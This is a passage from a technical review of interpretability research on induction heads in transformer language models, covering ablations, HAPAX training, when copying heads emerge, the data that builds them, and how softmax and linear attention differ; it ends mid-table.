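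Xu removed some of these heads to see whether they still mattered. Removing the Pythia heads that later lost the pattern lowered accuracy on the copying test by about 10 percentage points when they formed, but did not lower it by the end of training, when they attended mostly to the first token of the text. One of OLMoE's two formerly leading heads had instead come to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3 points. That is a large drop given that the models' accuracy on this test was only 4 to 5% by then, but at such low accuracy, chance variation can also be large relative to the effect. Xu therefore compared each removal with the removal of random heads from the same layers. Each of the three models comes from a single training run, so the same heads may not change roles in another.

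Which heads become induction heads also varies between runs. Fittschen and colleagues trained their baseline model three times from different random starting points. Twelve of its 144 heads became induction heads in at least one run, but none did in more than one.

When several heads can copy, removing the best one may do little damage. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested this in *Reading Without a Reader*, using eight open models with up to 410 million weights from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Every model had at least one head with a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, where chance is about 0.01. Saldaña Ulloa removed the highest-scoring head and measured how much worse the model became at completing copied sequences, then did the same with 24 random heads for comparison.

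The top head clearly mattered more than random heads in three of the eight models (OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m). In Pythia-70m, removing it lowered the copying score by 1.4, one of the largest drops, but this was less than one standard deviation worse than the average for a random head, so it isn't strong evidence that the top head was special. The drop was only about an eighth of the model's total score of 11.4, so most of the copying survived.

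In five of the eight models, removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered the copying score more than removing the head did. In Pythia-70m, for example, removing the network lowered the score by 2.2. The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward network has many more weights than a single head, 24 times as many in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. Other induction heads can also compensate for a missing one, whereas nothing else in the layer performs the feed-forward network's function. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute copying in ordinary language models to attention alone. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits play a causal part, not that attention matters more than the feed-forward networks.

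Pretraining on text still reliably produces copying heads, though not the same ones each time. Scherlis's team at Redwood Research found them "reliably appearing" in its two-layer models. Tom Lieberum reports likely examples in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in another comment published with the article by Olsson and colleagues. The models in these studies differ in architecture, training text and position encoding, and range in size from two layers to 13 billion weights. All of them use softmax attention, and every one with at least two ordinary layers had heads that find an earlier match and attend to what followed it.

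## How much in-context learning depends on copying

Copying heads appear early in training, and small models depend on them for most of their in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues extend this to a much stronger hypothesis, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too. Literal copying could hardly account for that much, since it can't produce a word that isn't in the prompt, such as "Cairo" for Egypt's capital. The hypothesis therefore relies on a looser, "fuzzy" kind of induction, in which the head finds something similar to the current token and promotes something similar to what came next.

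### Induction heads that do more than repeat

The best support comes from three heads in a model with 13 billion weights. Olsson and colleagues scored each head on repeated random tokens, then examined its behavior on meaningful text.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal-copying head repeats names and phrases. The translation head, described earlier, works across English, French and German. The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines they wrote, each of which followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and the template's number. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has the wrong pattern. It put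 about 65% of its attention on lines of the right type. If the templates are equally common, a head that ignored them would put about 25% there.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that one head may do such different things because copying is a special case of a more general operation, much as translating English into English is copying. Alternatively, the head may copy exactly when it reads the tokens themselves and more loosely when it reads earlier layers' representations of them. If those layers represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly, the same matching operation will find either.

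Olsson and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say they only make the hypothesis plausible. They didn't remove the heads to see whether translation got worse. The pattern-matching head's answer, the template's number, is already in the text, so only the translation head helps produce a word that isn't there. For large models in general, the argument is mostly by analogy with small models, which go through the same changes in training. But Olsson and colleagues accept that large models have many more heads, which leaves more room for other multi-layer circuits to contribute.

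### Heads that carry the task

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads as rival explanations of few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a new case after a few worked examples. Earlier work had found that the output of function-vector heads acts as a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. If researchers record this output while a model reads pairs of opposites, then add it to the model's computation on another prompt, the model tends to give opposites there too.

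To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar a^{t}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and put the averaged output back in. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, a := \bar a^{t}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

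In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated, and in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% of all heads. Removing induction heads without accounting for this correlation lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads.

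Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so results from very small models may not carry over to larger ones.

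The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for where they attend in sequences of random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The weak effect of removing induction heads is harder to dismiss, because it is measured against the effect of removing random heads.

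Induction heads may still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

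### Copying words and copying meanings

Translation depends on both which word to translate and which language to put it in. Feucht and colleagues, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that different heads carry these two pieces of information. They first looked for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. "Waxwing", for example, can take up three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the word was due to be repeated and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. If this raised the probability of the second token, "ax", the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token.

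The heads that scored highest on this test, called concept induction heads, tend to attend to the end of a word, where models usually store its meaning. Ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to be copied. In Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with seven billion weights, removing concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. Without ordinary induction heads, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

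With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased when asked to repeat a sentence. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". After the same removal, a Llama-3 model rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Feucht and colleagues then transplanted the output of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model gave the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. When they transplanted the output of function-vector heads instead, the model kept the second prompt's word but gave it in a different language.

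The separation isn't perfect. It was weaker for single-token words, and removing token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b than in the other three models. In both Llama models, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head. But exact copying and translation clearly depend on different sets of heads, even if some heads, like the one Olsson and colleagues found, contribute to both.

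### Training without a reward for repetition

Removing heads from a finished model can't show whether it needed them earlier in order to develop its other abilities. Şahin and colleagues tested this by changing what training rewards. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves out of the loss every token that completes a pair of neighbouring tokens already seen in the context:

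$$\text{HAPAX loss} = -\,\frac{\sum_{n} m_{n+1}\,\log p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\sum_{n} m_{n+1}},$$

where $m_{n+1}$ is 1 if the pair $(x_n, x_{n+1})$ is new and 0 if it has already occurred. In "a b c a b c", the second "b" and the second "c" don't count. The second "a" does, because "c a" is a new pair. The model still reads the repeated tokens, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

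More direct methods had failed. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from usual. When they kept resetting the weights of any head that developed the pattern, a smaller model ended up with three times the usual number of such heads.

The main experiment compared two models with a billion weights each, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the Pythia design and 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, a control model whose training skipped the same number of randomly chosen positions repeated 93.5% of tokens correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. HAPAX also lowered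 accuracy on few-shot tasks where the answer appears in the question. When the task was to pick the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

The main question was what would happen on 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming capitals or forming plurals, where the answer doesn't appear in the question. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears by chance in the five worked examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested each model again with examples whose answers never matched the right one. The table gives the results from the 2026 conference version, including a stricter variant and a larger pair of models.

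| HAPAX model | Right answer in examples | Ordinary model, average | HAPAX, average | HAPAX better, of tasks with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | possible | 20.6% | 19.5% | 13 of 22 |
| 1 billion weights | excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% | 26 of 28 |
| 1 billion, stricter | possible | 20.6% | 10.9% | 7 of 24 |
| 1 billion, stricter | excluded | 15.1% | 12.8% | 16 of 26 |
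| 2.8 billion weights | possible | 23.0% | 25.2% | 19 of 27 |
| 2.8 billion weights | excluded | 18.4% | 30.3% | 29 of 29 |

The 26 of 28 result does not prove that copying gets in the way of learning, because HAPAX both removes the reward for copying and trains the model to avoid it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is wrong by construction. The HAPAX model did get worse at repeating natural text as training went on. In few-shot prompts, each answer follows the same separator, so this avoidance helps if the right answer never appears in the examples and hurts if it does. Neither version of the test is therefore a neutral comparison. On sentiment classification, excluding the right answer from the examples cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%.

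This problem matters less for some results, such as those on turning singulars into plurals. There, excluding the answer made no difference to either model, and HAPAX scored 76.6% against the other model's 63.9%. Its tendency to avoid earlier answers may still have helped. But a model can't reach that level just by avoiding wrong answers, so HAPAX kept the ability despite a large loss of copying.

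The stricter variant also left out pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. Accuracy at repeating random tokens fell by 89%, and the model did worse than the ordinary one on most tasks in the standard test, though it named capitals about as well (29.1% against 29.6%). The tasks may need some copying, or the model may have done worse because the variant excluded 52.5% of the training tokens, including many unrelated to copying. The random control does not help separate these explanations, because it matched only the milder rule.

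### What the in-context learning score measures

The 500th token of a text has about ten times as much text before it as the 50th, so the current token and the one after it are more likely to have appeared together already. Copying therefore improves predictions more at the 500th token than at the 50th. When a model learns to copy, its in-context learning score should jump even if it has learned nothing else about using context.

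Şahin and colleagues' results fit this. In two additional runs, the ordinary model's score peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps and then settled at 0.42, while the HAPAX model's score stayed near zero and later became negative. But both models' accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the right answer excluded, stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then rose at the same time. The ordinary model's score jumped too early to mark the start of this ability, which the HAPAX model acquired without any jump.

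The HAPAX model's score is negative partly because the measure includes repeated tokens that the model was trained not to predict. A fairer test keeps only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On those texts, the ordinary model's score had no sudden jump and didn't differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. This is good evidence that the well-known jump in the score comes mostly from copying, but it doesn't show that the score measures only induction heads at every model size. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, but the difference shrank as models grew.

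### A case where copying is enough

Copying alone is sometimes enough to produce an impressive result. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave a language model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The model learned to predict valid next steps. When they plotted its internal vectors for the 16 words in two dimensions, the grid appeared. They concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the grid and was using them to predict the next step.

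Arditi argues otherwise in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Every step in the walk leads to a neighbour on the grid, so if "bird" once followed "apple", predicting "bird" after the next "apple" is always valid. The model can therefore make valid predictions by copying, without representing the grid. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability given to valid next words reached about 0.90. Removing the top four induction heads reduced it to about 0.60, and removing the top 32 reduced it to 0.40. Removing 32 random heads instead left it at about 0.85.

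Previous-token heads could account for the grid in the plot as well, because the preceding word, which they mix into each position, is always a neighbour in this walk. Arditi gave each of 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors,

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. One such step was enough to make the grid appear. In the language model, the grid survived the removal of induction heads but not of previous-token heads.

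The simple version of this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. The grid may also be part of how the copying heads help, and not just a by-product. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a reply on a personal blog, Ransome reports that removing three directions that hold the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions did no harm. Either way, copying explains most of the performance on this task, but this is a task that copying can solve, unlike finding "Cairo".

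### What defenders of the strong claim can reply

HAPAX weakens induction heads without removing them. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the HAPAX model. That head took about 1,800 steps to develop, without the usual sudden rise. The HAPAX model also regained some of its ability to copy random tokens after step 5,000. One good induction head, or several weak ones, may therefore be enough to support later abilities.

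Some of the surviving heads don't copy. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the matched token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The altered loss rewards this suppression. These heads' matching may still be useful for other purposes.

Şahin and colleagues report that removing just the top two previous-token heads from the ordinary model brought accuracy close to zero, although the HAPAX models were less affected. These heads form the first half of the induction circuit, which may therefore be important for tasks that the second half doesn't solve.

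Defenders can also reply that their hypothesis was always about fuzzy induction. Concept heads fit that description quite well, and they developed in the HAPAX model with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. If they count as induction heads, HAPAX never suppressed the mechanism in question. This reply is fair, but it weakens the case for the strong claim, because much of the evidence concerned heads identified by exact repetition and a sudden rise in the in-context learning score, and neither is a good guide to concept heads.

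Function-vector heads are harder to explain by copying. They also developed under HAPAX, and removing them hurt accuracy on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. They carry the task, such as "translate into English". The task doesn't appear in the examples as a token to copy, so the model has to infer it from several pairs of inputs and answers. None of these experiments shows how it does so, but in-context gradient descent is one candidate.

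## The text and training settings that make copying heads form

Training settings affect when copying heads form during pretraining, and how the text repeats itself affects whether they form at all. Aoyama and colleagues varied both.

### Predicting when the heads emerge

They trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers and 50 million weights, and the others had 12 layers and 125 million weights or 24 layers and 350 million. The researchers varied the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$. $B$ is the number of sequences used for each weight update, and $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. They tried batches of 4 to 512 sequences with contexts of 1,024 tokens, and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens with batches of 16.

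For each run, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight segments to the curve, which is flat at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. They took the first bend as the point of emergence, so their results concern the start of the climb, not its end.

With larger batches or longer contexts, the heads emerged after fewer updates. Contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens produced no induction heads at all. The researchers left those runs out, added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and fitted a formula for the number of updates $U$ to the resulting 35 models:

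$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000 .$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before the heads emerge is

$$N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, $B^{0.63}$ is about 5.74 and $C^{0.38}$ about 13.93. The law therefore predicts about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Three runs with these settings averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens.

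Doubling the batch size cuts the predicted number of updates needed to form copying heads by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. An update on more tokens therefore does more to form the heads, but not in proportion to the number of tokens.

Varying model size from 50 million to 7 billion weights made no detectable difference. When the researchers added model size to the formula, its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.13.

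Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the law's accuracy because both counts contain the factor $BC$, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates in runs left out of the fit, the law explained 77 to 93% of the variance.

The law also works well for a model that was not used to fit it. For the 127-million-parameter model of Fittschen and colleagues, trained on batches of eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts that induction heads form after about 39 million tokens, or roughly 27 million words of their text. This is within the observed range of 15 to 30 million words.

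Still, a pure power law can't hold everywhere. In Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 reduced the average number of updates before the heads formed from 3,200 to about 970, but raising it to 512 reduced the average only to about 810. Very long contexts seemed to delay the heads, perhaps because the right position is harder to find among more candidates. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the runs the researchers trained themselves.

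Model size may affect when induction heads form in very small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained four small Pythia models with the same batch and context size and identified the period in which one induction head formed in each. This period ended at about step 2,000 in the model with 14 million weights, but at about step 800 in the one with 160 million. This is compatible with the law, because the law's range does not extend down to 14 million weights and the climb can end later without starting later.

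Copying heads can form earlier without improving the model. In Aoyama and colleagues' two-layer runs, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Increasing it beyond 64 still made them form earlier but raised the final loss, because training on a billion tokens with larger batches allows fewer updates.

### Bursty data

Researchers had suspected for some time that repetition in the training data encourages models to use their context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this with pictures of handwritten characters in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. A training sequence had eight pictures, each followed by its label, then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either store the labels in its weights or look for the same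 character earlier in the sequence.

The researchers varied the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. They then tested the model on new characters with newly assigned labels, so memorised labels were useless. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on this test but worse at recalling memorised labels.

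Burstiness worked only when there were many characters, most of them rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made models rely more on the context, presumably because each label became harder to memorise. In most runs, a model was good at either using the context or recalling memorised labels, but not both. Models did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found among words in natural languages.

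These models learned from labelled pictures, and training rewarded them only for predicting the last label, so the experiment was quite different from language-model pretraining. It still showed that the statistics of the data can determine whether a Transformer uses its context. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) have since worked out mathematically how data statistics affect the competition between context use and memorisation in simplified attention-only models.

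### Frequency and reliability

For ordinary text, Aoyama and colleagues split burstiness into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by something that has followed it before. In the sequence

$$\text{a b c d e f a b e f},$$

the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second "a" is again followed by "b", and the second "e" by "f". But "e" follows the second "b", where "c" followed the first, and nothing follows the last "f". Two of four repeats keep their old continuation, so the reliability is 0.5.

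An induction head needs text in which tokens repeat and what followed a token earlier helps predict what follows it now. Without repeated tokens, the head has nothing to match, and if the match doesn't help predict the next token, copying doesn't lower the loss.

To vary the two separately, the researchers generated artificial text. They counted how often each token follows each other token in web text, drew sequences of 64 tokens from these probabilities, and then imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models, each on a different combination. A curve fitted to the highest prefix-matching score in each model puts the boundary between forming and not forming induction heads at

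$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |

The boundary is where the fitted score passes one half, so weaker heads can form slightly below it. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the two values swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

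The web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments is less reliable than the formula requires, yet models trained on it formed induction heads. Stretches of 1,024 tokens have a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14, while the formula requires a reliability of about 0.21. At 64 tokens, the length used for the artificial text, the gap is wider, with a reliability of 0.07 against the required 0.30. The comparison isn't exact, because the artificial text had the chosen rates only in its second half, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

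A more plausible reason is that every token in the artificial text had the same reliability. In real text, a rare surname may be followed by the same word nearly every time, while "the" is followed by almost anything. The average reliability is low, but a model can learn to copy from the reliable cases. The formula is therefore better evidence about the relative importance of the two quantities than about how much repetition real text needs for copying heads to form.

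Repetition in real text also affects how induction heads form. In a separate test, the researchers selected 64-token stretches of web text so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair. With a larger share, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher, though it didn't clearly start rising earlier. With a share of 30%, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens of training. This is consistent with HAPAX, which weakened induction heads by removing the reward for predicting repeated pairs.

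In the last experiments, the researchers generated text from fully artificial probabilities. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the text had three properties of natural language: each token affected the next, tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, and a few tokens were much more common than the rest. When repetition was very high, categories and uneven token frequencies no longer mattered.

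### Which passages help

Averages over a corpus don't identify the passages that build the heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the researchers estimated the influence of each training sample $z$ on one head:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and both gradients are taken only over the head's own weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and the researchers approximate it because calculating it exactly would take too much computation. The score is positive if giving the sample more weight in training would make the head copy better.

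The estimate rests on several approximations, so the researchers checked it by retraining models with 14 to 160 million weights. When they stopped the model from learning from the most influential samples, at most about 10% of the total, the heads formed later. When they repeated those samples, the heads formed sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The heads ended up about equally strong in all cases.

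Many of the most influential samples look like junk. They include XML files, LaTeX source, program code, database records and the repeated string "Aczg". Repetition doesn't fully explain their effect. The researchers also inserted control samples containing the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and these sped up the heads' formation less than the influential samples did. It is unclear what else the influential samples have in common.

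The heads' sudden appearance doesn't seem to come from an unusual run of text, because the influential samples were spread evenly over the steps the researchers examined. When they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from the beginning or end of the period, these worked too. For the 14-million-weight model, the period was steps 1,000 to 1,999 of a run that normally lasts 143,000, so the finding applies only to the time around the heads' formation. Within that time, the supply of useful text is steady, so the sudden rise has to come from how the weights respond to it. Several theories try to explain this response.

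The researchers generated new text with these patterns by having a language model describe the structure of the top samples and write programs to produce more text like them. Adding this text raised the induction scores of four Pythia models by 10 to 16% at the end of the period studied. Patterns found with the smallest model helped the 160-million-weight model more than patterns found with the 160-million-weight model itself (9.8% against 2.6%), which suggests that similar text builds the heads in models of different sizes, at least among small ones.

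### Carrying the circuit from one text to another

If copying is independent of what the tokens mean, a model should be able to learn it from one kind of text and use it on another. Fittschen and colleagues tested this by training models on one text, then on English. Between the two stages, they replaced the tokenizer, the token vectors and the output layer so that nothing tied to particular words could carry over. They compared these models with a baseline trained only on the second-stage English.

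The first-stage texts included English, German, Turkish, and English with every word replaced by its part of speech, such as "noun". They also included Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language with 64 kinds of bracket, in which every bracket must eventually close but pairs of different kinds may cross. The table shows how much the best model of each kind reduced perplexity, the exponential of the loss, after training on 10 million words of second-stage English.

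| First-stage text | Reduction in perplexity | Induction circuit after first stage |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | yes |
| Turkish | 37% | yes |
| German | 35% | yes |
| Parts of speech | 20% | yes |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 11% | no |

Training on Shuffle-Dyck brackets doesn't produce the copying circuit, which fits the finding about reliability. Shuffle-Dyck has only 128 different tokens, so they repeat constantly, but what followed a bracket last time is a poor guide to what follows it now. This is probably why the circuit doesn't form, though Fittschen and colleagues didn't measure Shuffle-Dyck's reliability.

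The models that started with English or parts of speech lost most of their lead as the baseline formed its own induction heads. To test whether the circuit caused the lead, the researchers copied ("grafted") parts of the English-trained model into a model with random weights, then trained the resulting model on 30 million words of English. Grafting the two previous-token heads, the four induction heads and the whole first layer recovered 79% of the lead. Grafting six random heads from the same layers in place of the circuit's six heads recovered 37%, and grafting the first layer alone recovered 14%.

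They also did the reverse, giving these parts new random weights in the English-trained model and keeping everything else. Only 6% of the head start remained. Much of that loss comes from the first layer, which supplies signals that the copying heads depend on. Randomising only the six heads left 59% of the head start.

Unlike a grafted circuit, which might still carry some knowledge of English in its weights, the circuit that the researchers wrote by hand can't carry any, because they set its weights from a few measurements on random tokens. It recovered 102% of the head start, with a perplexity of 70.5 after 30 million words, compared with 70.9 for the full English-trained model and 88.4 for the baseline. The excess over 100% is within the variation between runs. At this point in training, the advantage of earlier training on 100 million words of English therefore came almost entirely from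 the ability to copy.

The advantage had faded by 300 million words, when the English-trained model's perplexity was only about 1% below the baseline's, which is within the noise. The model that had started with brackets was 3% below the baseline, but the researchers didn't investigate why. Installing the circuit saves a model only the short time it would take to learn copying from text. The researchers tested the grafts and the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words.

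### Giving the model another way to copy

Changes to the architecture can also affect how many induction heads a model has. When a model gains layers during training, the growth procedure can copy early induction heads into later layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports that most of the final model's strongest induction heads come from these copies, which develop further as training continues.

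Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, reduced the number instead, by adding a second output that does the copying. This output compares the final vector at the current position with those at earlier positions and gives each position a softmax weight $\alpha_t(i)$. The probability of copying a token $v$ is the total weight on the positions that hold it:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{i \le t,\; x_i = v} \alpha_t(i), \qquad p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v).$$

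At each position, the model computes $\lambda_t$, the share of the prediction that comes from copying. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, with no extra reward for copying.

Ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights had 13 to 15 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 on a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once. Models of the same size with the copying output had four such heads but were better at copying. When the repeated sequence was 1,024 tokens long, an ordinary model with full attention did worse than uniform guessing among all tokens, whereas its counterpart with the copying output copied almost perfectly.

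The copying output replaces the induction head, but the model probably still needs something like a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Godey and Artzi argue that the ordinary output layer makes copying harder to learn than it looks. By their measurement, the training signal loses more than 99% of its size as it passes back through this layer, because the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the vectors the layer reads. The copying output chooses among positions in the context, which are far fewer than the words in the vocabulary, so more of the signal gets through. When the researchers blocked the signal from the copying output to the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. The copying output also didn't improve models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the dimension of their vectors.

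## How softmax and linear attention differ in learning to copy

To copy a token, a head has to put nearly all its attention on one position. Suppose a text has 100 positions, and a head scores one of them $s$ points higher than the other 99, which all have the same score. The favoured position then has a softmax weight of

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+99}.$$

In a text with 100 positions, softmax gives the position being copied half the weight if its score is 4.6 higher than each of the others, because $e^{4.6}$ is about 99. A lead of 9.2 gives it 99%. With 10,000 positions, the same weights require leads of 9.2 and 13.8, so the lead only has to grow by 4.6 when the text is a hundred times as long.

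Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, whereas a position's share in linear attention depends on their ratios. If one position scores 10 and 99 others score 1, softmax gives the first position 98.8% of the weight. In linear attention its share is 10/109, or about 9%, and scaling up all the scores doesn't change this. Linear attention can pick out a single position only if the scores of all the others are close to zero.

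### Position codes that interfere

Suppose each of the 100 positions has its own code, a random unit vector with 64 entries. A previous-token head's query equals the code of the position it should copy from, so that position scores exactly 1. Every other position scores the dot product of two unrelated codes, which is zero on average but typically about $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ in magnitude.

In linear attention, each of these small scores lets a little of the wrong value through. If the values are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, the 99 wrong contributions add up to a vector of length

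$$\sqrt{99/64} \approx 1.24,$$

so the interference is about 1.2 times as large as the signal. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because it enlarges both equally.

Softmax attention, by contrast, copies almost exactly when the scores are multiplied by 20. The right position then scores 20, and the others typically score between −2.5 and 2.5. Since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million and the other 99 exponentials add up to only about 2,000, the wrong positions together get a few millionths of the weight.

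With linear attention, the right token can still get the highest logit, because it has a weight of 1 while the interference is spread over 99 tokens with weights of around 0.125 each. But a later head that reads this output, as an induction head does, gets a much noisier signal than it would from softmax.

Linear attention copies exactly if the codes are orthogonal, because every wrong position then scores zero. However, 64 dimensions allow only 64 orthogonal codes, so 100 positions would need 100 dimensions. *Direct access attention* (2026) traces this limit to older work on memory. Linear attention adds all its key–value pairs into one matrix, which is the correlation matrix memory that Anderson and Kohonen described in 1972. The pairs begin to interfere when their number is comparable to the dimension of the keys. Softmax attention keeps the pairs separate and compares the query with each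 key. MINERVA 2, Hintzman's model of human memory from the 1980s, works similarly but cubes the similarities instead of exponentiating them.

### Learning to output the previous token

Both kinds of attention can therefore copy, given enough dimensions. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared how the two learn to copy. They trained one-layer, one-head models on sequences of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five. The correct output at each position was the preceding token, except at the first position, where it was the last token of the sequence.

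The researchers describe the table of attention weights, $A$, as a mixture of two patterns:

$$A = c_{\text{avg}}\,\frac{J}{L} + c_{\text{copy}}\,\frac{R}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length, $J$ has a 1 in every entry, and $R$ has a 1 for the preceding position and 0 elsewhere. The quantities $c_{\text{avg}}$ and $c_{\text{copy}}$ measure the strength of uniform averaging and of copying. In linear attention they can vary independently, and both can be zero. In softmax attention the weights in each row must sum to one, so $c_{\text{avg}} = 1 - c_{\text{copy}}/\sqrt{L}$, and copying can grow only if averaging shrinks.

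Lavie and colleagues calculate which attention pattern is most probable after a model starts from random weights and trains on a given number of sequences. A pattern is more probable the better it fits the data and the smaller the weights needed to produce it. To test this theory, they trained ten models of each kind at each of 14 training-set sizes.

| Training sequences | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
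|---|---|---|
| 20 | averages evenly | contributes nothing |
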